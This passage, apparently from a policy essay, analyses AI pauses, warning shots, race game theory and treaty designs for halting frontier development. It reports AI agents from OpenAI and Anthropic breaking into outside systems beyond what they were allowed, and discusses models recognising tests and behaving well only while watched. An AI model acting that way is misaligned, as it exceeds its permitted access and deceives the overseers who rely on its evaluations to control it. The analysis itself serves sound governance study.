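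In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" in Washington in the weeks since Amodei's September essay. Congress had also been far from agreement in mid-September, so the same is probably true of the whole period since July.

States have moved faster. AP reports that several have begun aggressively passing AI laws, and Democrats gained full control of six more states in November. But a state law is a weak way to stop AI development, because a company could move the work elsewhere.

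Outside the United States, political leaders have mostly made appeals. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control. China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave a similar warning, but that was the week before OpenAI's disclosure.

### Whether public opinion moved

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". The poll came after the break-in, but it doesn't show that the break-in changed anyone's mind. The resignations may also have come before the poll, and many Americans had been uneasy about AI for years. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites testimony from March 2023 that Americans were already "more concerned than excited about AI".

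To detect a change, pollsters would need to have asked the same question of a similar sample before 21 July. Even then, if two polls each surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen people and the results were near 64 per cent, a difference of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. Pollsters would also have to separate the effect of the break-in from the effects of other events that summer.

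People who say AI is moving "too fast" also don't necessarily support a pause. They might say it because they fear for their jobs, or because they want more testing while development continues. The midterm exit poll has a similar problem. More than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but somebody angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill would give the same answer as somebody afraid of losing control of AI.

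Campaigners are now trying to turn this unease into support for a stop. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects the case for unrestricted development to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken. He may be right, but Congress still hadn't passed a law by December, even though a majority already thought in September that AI was moving too fast. Public concern may matter more in January, when the members who campaigned on it take their seats.

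## Why one developer's pause needs others to stop too

Even if the new Congress gave officials the power to halt every developer in the United States, developers elsewhere could continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the stop elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

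A company rarely loses its place among competitors by pausing for a few weeks, which is probably one reason several companies managed to pause in 2026. Pausing is harder when the problem will take longer to solve than the developer's lead over its rivals will last. The developer must then either resume with the problem unsolved or let a rival overtake it, quite possibly with the same problem.

### A race that both sides expect to lose

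Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this choice as a game between two countries that are both close to deploying AGI. The paper first circulated in December 2025. Its subtitle mentions a "suicide region", meaning the conditions under which a country deploys a system even though it expects to lose by doing so. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

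- V, the value of a system that works as intended
- π, the probability that the system is safe
- D, the cost of a catastrophe to each country
- I, the leader's investment
- S, the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero

The leader can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

A catastrophe would hit both countries, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and disappears when a country compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

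V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan describes a "cancellation effect", in which a catastrophe could do ten times as much harm without making either country more willing to let the other go first.

A country with no rival would compare deploying with not deploying, and would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. In the suicide region, V lies between the two thresholds, so each country expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if the other deploys instead. If a warning shot convinces both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, only the upper threshold rises, so the region grows.

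Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In the AGI race, holding back offers no such protection, because the rival deploys anyway.

### The race in numbers

This example simplifies Tan's model by leaving out the investment and giving the loser nothing. Winning is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each side, and each side's system has a 0.2 probability of causing one. If one side yields, its rival deploys. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 for racing and winning, and −0.2 × 1,000 = −200 for yielding. Both are bad, but racing is better by 80.

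Tan also considers the case where each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Each side then has an extra reason to race, which is to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous system. Tan calls this the *saviour premium*. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two risks, so it grows with the feared harm.

| What each side believes | Racing yields | Yielding yields | Gap in favour of racing |
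|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems have a risk of 0.2, and a catastrophe costs 1,000 | −120 | −200 | 80 |
| The same, after a warning doubles the feared cost | −320 | −400 | 80 |
| The rival's risk is 0.3, and a catastrophe costs 1,000 | −120 | −300 | 180 |
| The same, after a warning doubles the feared cost | −320 | −600 | 280 |

In the first two rows, the warning does not change the gap. In the last two, it increases the gap from 180 to 280, which could speed up the race. Tan therefore predicts that a warning shot will not end the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

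If both sides stop, each gets 0, which is better than any figure in the table. If each side were certain the other would stop, neither would want to race, because deploying alone still yields −120.

### What the prediction depends on

Tan's result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever happens. Suppose instead that a side thinks its rival will stop with probability q if it stops too, and that a side that races always deploys first. Stopping yields −200 × (1 − q), which is better than −120 if q is above 0.4. A side that puts its rival's risk at 0.3 needs q to be above 0.6. After a warning doubles the feared cost, these thresholds fall to 0.2 and about 0.47. The warning therefore gives a country more reason to race against a determined rival, but it also means the country needs less trust in its rival to join a stop.

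A RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. As Tan describes it, cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. So the two models differ mainly in whether each side, when the warning comes, still thinks the other might stop.

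A warning can change beliefs about risk as well as cost. If both sides came to believe that either system had a 0.5 chance of failing, the gap would fall from 80 to 50, and they would still race. But if a warning exposed a fault in one side's system, that side might put its own risk at 0.3 and its rival's at 0.2. It would then get −230 from racing and −200 from yielding, so it would do better to yield. Its rival would have more reason to hurry, because it would be more worried about the faulty system. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI may have had more reason to stop than its competitors did.

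Tan also makes the strong assumption that the winner takes the whole prize, because AGI would let it dominate the loser in every field. That may be true of AGI, but it is clearly not true of the AI models that companies have released so far. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the prize, the first gap in the table would shrink from 80 to 32, and an investment of more than 32 would make yielding the better choice. Tan's model is about the last step of a race, so it doesn't imply that companies will never pause before then.

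Tan points out that the AI race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of extinction. The model would explain this, but so would the simpler possibility that the people racing thought the experts were wrong.

### Penalties, shared prizes and inspections

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. One is *private liability*, where a developer puts up money before deploying and loses it if the system is unsafe. Only the leader risks this money, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan shows that the suicide region disappears if the sum is at least 2D, the two sides' combined loss in a catastrophe. In the example 2D is 2,000, but with a prize of only 100, a sum of 400 would make racing no better than yielding. If each side put its rival's risk at 0.3, the sum would have to be 900, or 1,400 after the warning.

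As Tan accepts, no developer could put up twice the cost of global ruin, though smaller sums would still help and might suit smaller disasters. The proposal is also inconsistent. The formula charges the developer only if its system fails, but in the text the developer forfeits the money for deploying without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Under the second version, a penalty of 80 would be enough in the simplest case. A bigger problem is that the players are countries, and no existing regulator could make both pay.

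The other proposal is for the winner to share the prize. An equal split closes the first gap completely, because winning no longer brings any advantage. It doesn't help much if each side fears the other is careless about safety. With the rival's risk at 0.3, racing still comes out ahead by 105 under an equal split, nearly all of it from the saviour premium.

Verification shows each side what the other is doing. If inspections show that a rival is years from deploying, the leader has time to wait. But if they show that the rival is nearly ready, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. Tan calls this breakout and recommends combining verification with a shared prize. Inspections that confirm a rival has stopped are more useful than ones that only measure its progress, because they raise q.

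### How companies could pause together

Alaga and Schuett designed coordinated pausing to increase trust between companies. Under their five-step scheme, when one developer's model fails a test, the others also pause work on similar models, although nobody has settled how similar a model must be. The others can learn of the failure from the developer, a public announcement or a third party such as an auditor.

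The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
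| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, and the pauses of 2026 came fairly close to it. But Anthropic paused over break-ins by its own models, so even its pause isn't an example of a company stopping only because a rival's model had failed.

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other three versions. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be best for society and what companies might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests to every developer, and developers would agree in advance to stop when it told them to. But if several auditors competed for customers, developers could choose the most lenient one. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require developers to pause, since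 only then would a democratic government be involved in the decision.

### Objections to coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett worry most about competition law. An agreement between rivals to hold back products looks much like a cartel, and both Article 101 of the EU's main treaty and the American Sherman Act forbid agreements that restrict competition. American courts may not accept public benefit as a justification for an otherwise illegal agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, or that an auditor could tell the other companies about a failed test. They also mention that governments have granted exemptions in other industries. They are not competition lawyers, and they recommend that companies get a formal legal opinion. A legal duty to pause would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be following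 a regulator's rules instead of an agreement with their rivals.

Companies might also game the tests by training models to pass them without making the models safe. Auditors could make this harder by keeping the test questions secret, changing them often and including long sessions with human testers. These measures are less effective against a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over. A company could also release a different model from the one it submitted. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested, for instance, was not the one OpenAI released. An auditor can check for this by comparing the two models' digital fingerprints, though companies often keep updating a model after release.

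A company could also trigger a pause dishonestly, either to delay its rivals if it was ahead or to catch up if it was behind. The proposed safeguards are transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably require several teams to cooperate. These safeguards seem reasonable against outright fraud, but not against honest-looking disagreements over a borderline result.

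Developers outside the scheme are harder to deal with. Public pressure might persuade some of them to stop. Cloud companies could also require pauses in their contracts and cut off customers who ignored them, but a company with its own data centres wouldn't need a cloud provider. A company that had signed could also break the contract and pay the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest making penalties large and linking them to revenue.

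They thought Chinese developers were unlikely to catch up during a pause because the pause would be short, American export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build large language models for fear of their own government's reaction. The last reason now looks weak, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts China's best models only about seven months behind America's. The first reason still holds for a pause of a few weeks, but a year-long pause would need China to take part.

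### Three ways for states to stop together

In a conditional treaty, states agree on the rules in advance, and the strictest duties apply only to projects that cross a threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a threshold based on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A developer above the threshold would have to undergo audits of its models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could then pause the project if it found the risk unacceptable.

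This is the closest of the three designs to a tripwire. The compute threshold only determines which projects get examined, and the pause still depends on what the auditors find. Since tests can't reliably rule out danger, the treaty needs a rule for what to do when the auditors can't tell whether a project is safe. In Miotti (2025), *Taking control*, the developer has to show that a project is safe before starting it. Under such a rule, uncertainty is enough to stop a project, even without a warning sign. But if no test can prove that a system is safe, the rule might stop every project above the threshold.

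The next design is a halt triggered by evidence of acute risk, such as an AI system escaping from its developer and trying to gain power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the equipment, laws and institutions for such a halt an Off Switch, and want governments to build it before they need it. In their plan, governments would first contain the immediate danger, then pause dangerous development for months or years, and finally agree on a moratorium that could last decades. The United States might stop first and use its lead to negotiate with others. The sacrifice would make its commitment believable, but this approach only works if its lead lasts until the negotiations end.

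Barnett, Scher and Scher's co-authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett and Scher think a halt will be needed even without a dramatic emergency. But their argument for preparing for a halt could appeal to people who disagree, because an Off Switch leaves open the decision of whether to halt.

Miotti proposes something similar, with officials who watch for danger, an alarm that reaches the people in charge, and a way to shut down training or withdraw a model. Governments would hold drills and time how long a shutdown took. Such drills are sensible because OpenAI was slow to stop one of its own training runs in September.

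The third design limits training compute for everyone, whether or not a particular system looks dangerous. An early draft by Miotti and Wasil (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would rule out training another DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

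International proposals differ widely on where to set such a limit. Scholefield and colleagues found first thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the amount falls as training methods improve. Finke therefore expects models to keep getting better even under a strict limit. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict some research on training methods. Policing that research would be much harder than counting chips, and the restrictions would also stop some harmless work.

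### What has to exist before the signal

All three designs need officials to know where the chips are, be able to check what people are doing with them, and have the power to stop it. The designs differ in how soon these things must be in place. Governments could spend years finding chips and training inspectors for a compute limit, but they might have only days for an emergency halt.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find, partly because they use so much electricity. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored building. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, but nearly four years to reach the banned level. An unmonitored group that small could break the approval rule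 but not do much frontier training. The greater danger is that somebody secretly connects many small groups, and Barnett and Scher list training across scattered sites among the problems that still need research.

| What a joint stop needs | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | A few chip makers that officials could monitor, and some export controls | A global register, and a count of chips already sold |
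| A way to check how people use them | Government AI institutes and voluntary outside reviews | A right to inspect data centres in every country, and reliable devices on the chips |
| Authority to stop training | Companies' control over their own work, and limited American and European powers over access to models | A clear legal power to stop training, and any authority across borders |
| An agreed signal | Companies' own thresholds | A threshold that several governments accept |

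The missing devices would report what a chip was doing, or block its use in a training run that was too large. In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged that some of their proposed tools weren't ready, especially those that require hardware changes. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the chips in person at first, as Scher and colleagues propose. These visits make verification possible sooner, but they are more intrusive. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

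Barnett and Scher asked in 2025 whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development could do so the next day. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 only partly answered this, because it left the company free to train new models. A president might find other legal powers in an emergency, but a developer could challenge them in court, and none of them would apply to a data centre in another country.

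The conditional treaty could probably start soonest of the three designs, because several countries already have AI institutes and audits. But without inspections it would rely on developers to report their own compute, and a developer that wanted to avoid a pause would have a reason to underreport it.

### What would let a joint stop end

Whether a stop is worth its cost depends on what people do with the time. In Tan's model, the probability that a system is safe after research time τ is

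π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If they have reached 0.8, doubling the research time takes them to 0.96. In the simplified race, deploying would then yield 56 for the winner and −40 for the loser, a total of 16 where the total had been −320. So on these made-up numbers, a stop as long as all the safety research before it would turn a terrible bet into one that is worth taking overall, although the loser would still prefer that nobody deployed. This assumes that researchers learn as quickly without new frontier models to study, which many of them would dispute.

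Before development restarts, somebody has to decide that the systems are safe enough. Alaga and Schuett suggest that restarting should require harder and more varied tests than avoiding a pause. They also warn that capabilities could jump suddenly when a pause ends if developers have spent it improving their methods on smaller models.

The table shows how Finke grades seven kinds of condition for relaxing an international limit on compute. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability is how easily the signatories could tell that someone had met it.

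| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | Medium | High | The limit may outlast the danger |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Developers can prepare to sprint when it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Countries may dispute whether a withdrawal is justified |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | A quiet period under the limit says little about what happens without it |
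| A shared global AI project | Medium | High | It needs an unusual amount of cooperation |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how to measure it |
| Conditions that signatories write later | Not graded | Not graded | The hardest decision is still to come |

Waiting for a period without incidents before lifting a limit has problems similar to those of waiting for a warning shot before imposing one. It also gives anyone who wants to keep the limit a reason to cause an incident.

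Progress in safety is the most important condition for ending a pause, but a good test result can easily be mistaken for it. Finke describes a project by Zou and colleagues in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that allowed development to restart after the first result would have ended the pause too early.

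Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early. In 2002 the United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, although many countries don't recognise that withdrawal.

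Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. Finke includes this exit because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up, and would leave it out if every capable country had signed.

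This is a practical way to begin without settling the hardest question first. But if the limit lapses when the signatories disagree, a government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that only some signatories might need to agree to move to the next phase, which would stop one country from blocking a restart but not from blocking an extension. The limit could instead continue until the signatories agreed to relax it, but then countries that expected to win the race would have much less reason to sign.

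## How waiting for warning signs compares with other strategies

An international agreement to limit AI could take years to negotiate, so people who want one have to start working on it before any warning sign appears. Some of them think nobody should wait for a sign. Others would put standing limits on the pace of development, keep a careful developer in the lead, threaten to sabotage rivals, or make society better at withstanding harm. None of these strategies depends on all six links between a warning and a pause, but some rely on warning signs more than they seem to.

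### Halting before a warning

Barnett and Scher think a worldwide halt shouldn't depend on a disaster. They expect AI that greatly surpasses people to cause human extinction by default, because nobody understands how these systems work or can reliably steer them. They consider that ignorance enough to justify a halt, and a run of harmless models presumably wouldn't change their minds. The halt would last until researchers had "justified confidence" that they could continue without risking catastrophe.

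Some advocates of a halt admit that it would be difficult to achieve and would delay the benefits of AI, and that there may be no consensus for it yet. But the monitoring it requires would also help governments deal with other problems, such as terrorism, so it could appeal to officials who doubt that AI will ever escape control.

PauseAI thinks the obstacles to a pause are the race between companies and countries, and people's difficulty in grasping how fast AI is improving and how bad the result could be, rather than a lack of concern. It claims that 86 per cent of AI researchers consider the problem of controlling AI real and important, and that most of the public already want a slowdown. Its volunteers protest and lobby in the hope that a few governments will start treaty negotiations and others will join. It points out that treaties have banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals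 that damaged the ozone layer. However, few people depended on blinding lasers, and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs. Frontier AI is worth far more to its makers than either was, and it has no obvious substitute.

PauseAI's other route is to persuade one of three companies to stop. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines that TSMC uses. PauseAI says the whole industry would pause if any one of them stopped. That claim seems too strong, because developers could keep training with the chips they already have.

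An early halt avoids the first three links because no warning sign has to appear, reach the public or persuade anyone. It still requires decision-makers to stop, rivals to join them and researchers to use the time well, all without the help of a frightening event.

### Stopping now or waiting

A simple calculation shows what a person has to believe to prefer waiting over pausing now. Suppose continued development has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a pause causes a loss of 20. Pausing now causes that loss of 20 whether or not the danger is real. Someone who waits pauses only after a warning sign, but if there is no danger, there is still a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm.

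Let p be the chance of danger, L the loss, C the cost of a pause and f the false alarm rate. Let s be the probability that, if the danger is real, a signal leads to a successful stop. The expected cost of waiting is

p × [s × C + (1 − s) × L] + (1 − p) × f × C.

With the numbers above, this comes to 101.8 − 98s, which is less than 20 only if s is above about 83 per cent. If s depends on six equally strong links all holding, each must hold about 97 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones held, to reach that threshold.

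In general, waiting is better when

s > 1 − (1 − p)(1 − f)C / (p(L − C)).

The numerator is the average saving from waiting, which is 16.2 here. Waiting avoids the losses from a pause whenever there is neither danger nor a false alarm. The denominator is the value that waiting puts at risk, which is 98.

A higher cost of pausing can make waiting better than stopping now. If the pause costs 100 instead of 20, waiting is better as long as s is above 10 per cent, or about 68 per cent at each link. Above a cost of about 110, waiting is better even if no signal ever leads to a successful stop. A lower chance of danger also favours waiting. With the cost back at 20, waiting is better if s is above 65 per cent when the chance of danger is 5 per cent, but s only has to be above 10 per cent when the chance is 2 per cent. If the chance is below about 1.8 per cent, waiting is better whatever the value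 of s.

So two people could agree about every link and still disagree about whether to wait. The size of the loss matters just as much. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.12 per cent, which would make waiting an easy choice if the loss were 1,000. But that is only 50 times the loss from the pause, and many people would think human extinction far worse. If a sceptic set the loss at 100,000, s would have to be above 85 per cent again.

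The calculation assumes that a successful pause prevents the whole loss and that waiting does no other harm. But the warning itself could well do harm. If it does damage of 50 whenever the danger is real, the required value of s rises from 83 to 89 per cent.

The assumption that a pause would prevent the disaster is more doubtful for an early pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. Amodei compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If an early pause goes ahead but prevents the disaster only half the time, its expected loss rises to 70, and waiting is better when s is above about 32 per cent, or 83 per cent at each link.

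A campaign for a halt can also fail because nobody adopts the halt. This failure does much less harm, and everyone goes back to waiting for a warning sign. A low chance of success is therefore not a strong reason against asking for an early halt, though it may be a reason to work on something else.

On the original numbers, waiting looks like a poor choice, since even a 70 per cent chance at each link gives only a 12 per cent chance of a successful stop. But those numbers are for a pause that does little harm. The halt that Barnett and Scher want could last for decades, and someone who thinks this would badly harm medicine and economic growth could accept the arithmetic and still prefer to wait.

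### Holly Elmore's objections to hoping for a warning

Holly Elmore left another field to found PauseAI US after she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation. She objects to campaigners who say that all they can do is hope for a warning shot. She finds it callous for people who are supposed to be preventing disasters to look forward to one because it would make their work easier.

She also doubts that a disaster would help much. In her scenario, an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units concludes that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead. Several thousand people die, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. Some people argue about whether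 those patients should have been on life support, and people worry less the next time something similar happens.

Elmore thinks ChatGPT affected her so strongly because she already had a view about what a talking computer would mean. Campaigners should therefore teach people how to think about AI risk in general rather than present particular scenarios, which people tend to mistake for predictions. Elmore's case also suggests that people can know what an event would mean and still be shocked when it comes, so this teaching need not conflict with the idea that a warning has to be unexpected.

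The Hugging Face break-in supports her second objection. OpenAI said within days that its own agents were responsible, so the cause was much clearer than in her hospital story. People still disagreed about what the break-in meant, and those most alarmed, such as Amodei and Cotra, had been thinking about AI risk for years.

One reply to Elmore is that people can prepare for an event without wishing for it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes Dawn Song, an AI researcher at Meta, who argues that nobody can reliably build the capabilities to pace AI during a crisis and that "preparing before a crisis is the prudent path". Elmore would probably agree, because she wants campaigners to prepare the public. Her moral objection applies mainly to people who hope for a disaster and do little else. Campaigners could also prepare for times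 when officials are unusually willing to listen without anyone having been hurt, such as after an election.

Another reply is that early action may lack support. The two governments that matter most resisted even Amodei's request for a slower pace. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". They would presumably have resisted a proposal to stop altogether even more. This is a fair point about what governments would accept in September 2026, but it doesn't show that campaigners should wait, since support may never appear unless somebody works for it.

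A third reply is that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as aviation investigators do. If developers stopped before anything went wrong, they might have little to study. This is partly right, but researchers don't always need an accident. Anthropic produced some of the same misbehaviour in simulations when it trained a model on flawed tasks.

### Asking for brakes

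Many people inside the AI companies want tools to control the pace of AI development, rather than a halt now or reliance on a warning. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, more than a thousand of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world lacks these tools and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools.

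Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter asking the US for a way to pace AI, Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted mechanisms to be ready for later use and were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, so people could sign without agreeing on how strong the evidence of danger was. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed although he didn't know what form the mechanisms should take.

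John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, commented that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge, so the letter may have served the same function to a small extent. But a thousand signatures don't create a way to slow or pause AI development, and the letter did not specify how that would work or who would decide to do it.

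### Amodei's speed limit

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately. He had once said that much stronger action would require clearer evidence of danger, but in his essay he described two developments that had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

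His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, but also wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to WPXI. By that estimate, democracies would rarely gain more than a year even if they used up their whole lead. A longer delay would require China to slow down too, or the lead to grow. Amodei has supported tighter controls on chip exports and stronger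 protection against model theft, both ways to extend the lead.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the request into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The last would block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. These assessments would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

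The most unusual part is the speed limit, a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, except for safety work.

If each model needs the previous one to do most of the research, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the models become at research. A 60-day wait allows about six. Anthropic's present 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would hardly slow a very fast cycle. Unlike a tripwire, a required wait limits the pace even if every test misses the danger. But it doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be, and a developer could continue its research with older models during the wait.

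### OpenAI's limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of control, limits on how far AI can surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

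To set the thresholds, they propose using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, its perplexity over N words is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", and OpenAI now publishes its perplexity figures so that other companies can develop a shared measure from them. Altman and Brockman think a developer should pass the first threshold only if people can still monitor what the model is doing.

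Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. It also misses improvements such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model much better at planning an attack without changing its perplexity much. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. Diario TI sees the main difference between the two plans as whether decisions rest on the law, as in Amodei's, or on an agreement between companies, as in OpenAI's.

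Much like Miotti's treaty rule, both proposals would require a developer to show that it was safe to continue. They also share the rule's weakness. If nobody could show this for a very capable model, a measure meant to control the pace of development would halt it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as accusing the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

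Sacks, who had by then left his government post, returned to the subject the night Amodei published his September essay. According to Berkowitz, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a related complaint in November. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also said that Amodei said a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

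Both companies partly met Sacks's challenge by holding back some of their training that autumn without a law requiring it. Albergotti concluded in 2025 that Amodei and Clark were not faking their fears, but sincere people can still propose rules that suit them. For example, a $10 million audit would add 0.1 per cent to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion a year and 10 per cent to those of one that spends $100 million.

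The charge fits some proposals better than others. Compulsory audits could protect large companies unless the law exempted small ones. A waiting period modelled on Anthropic's rule would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would mostly restrain the leaders and give newcomers time to catch up. OpenAI's plan is easier to criticise on these grounds because the companies would agree on the limits among themselves and measure them with a metric OpenAI proposed.

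### Keeping a careful developer in front

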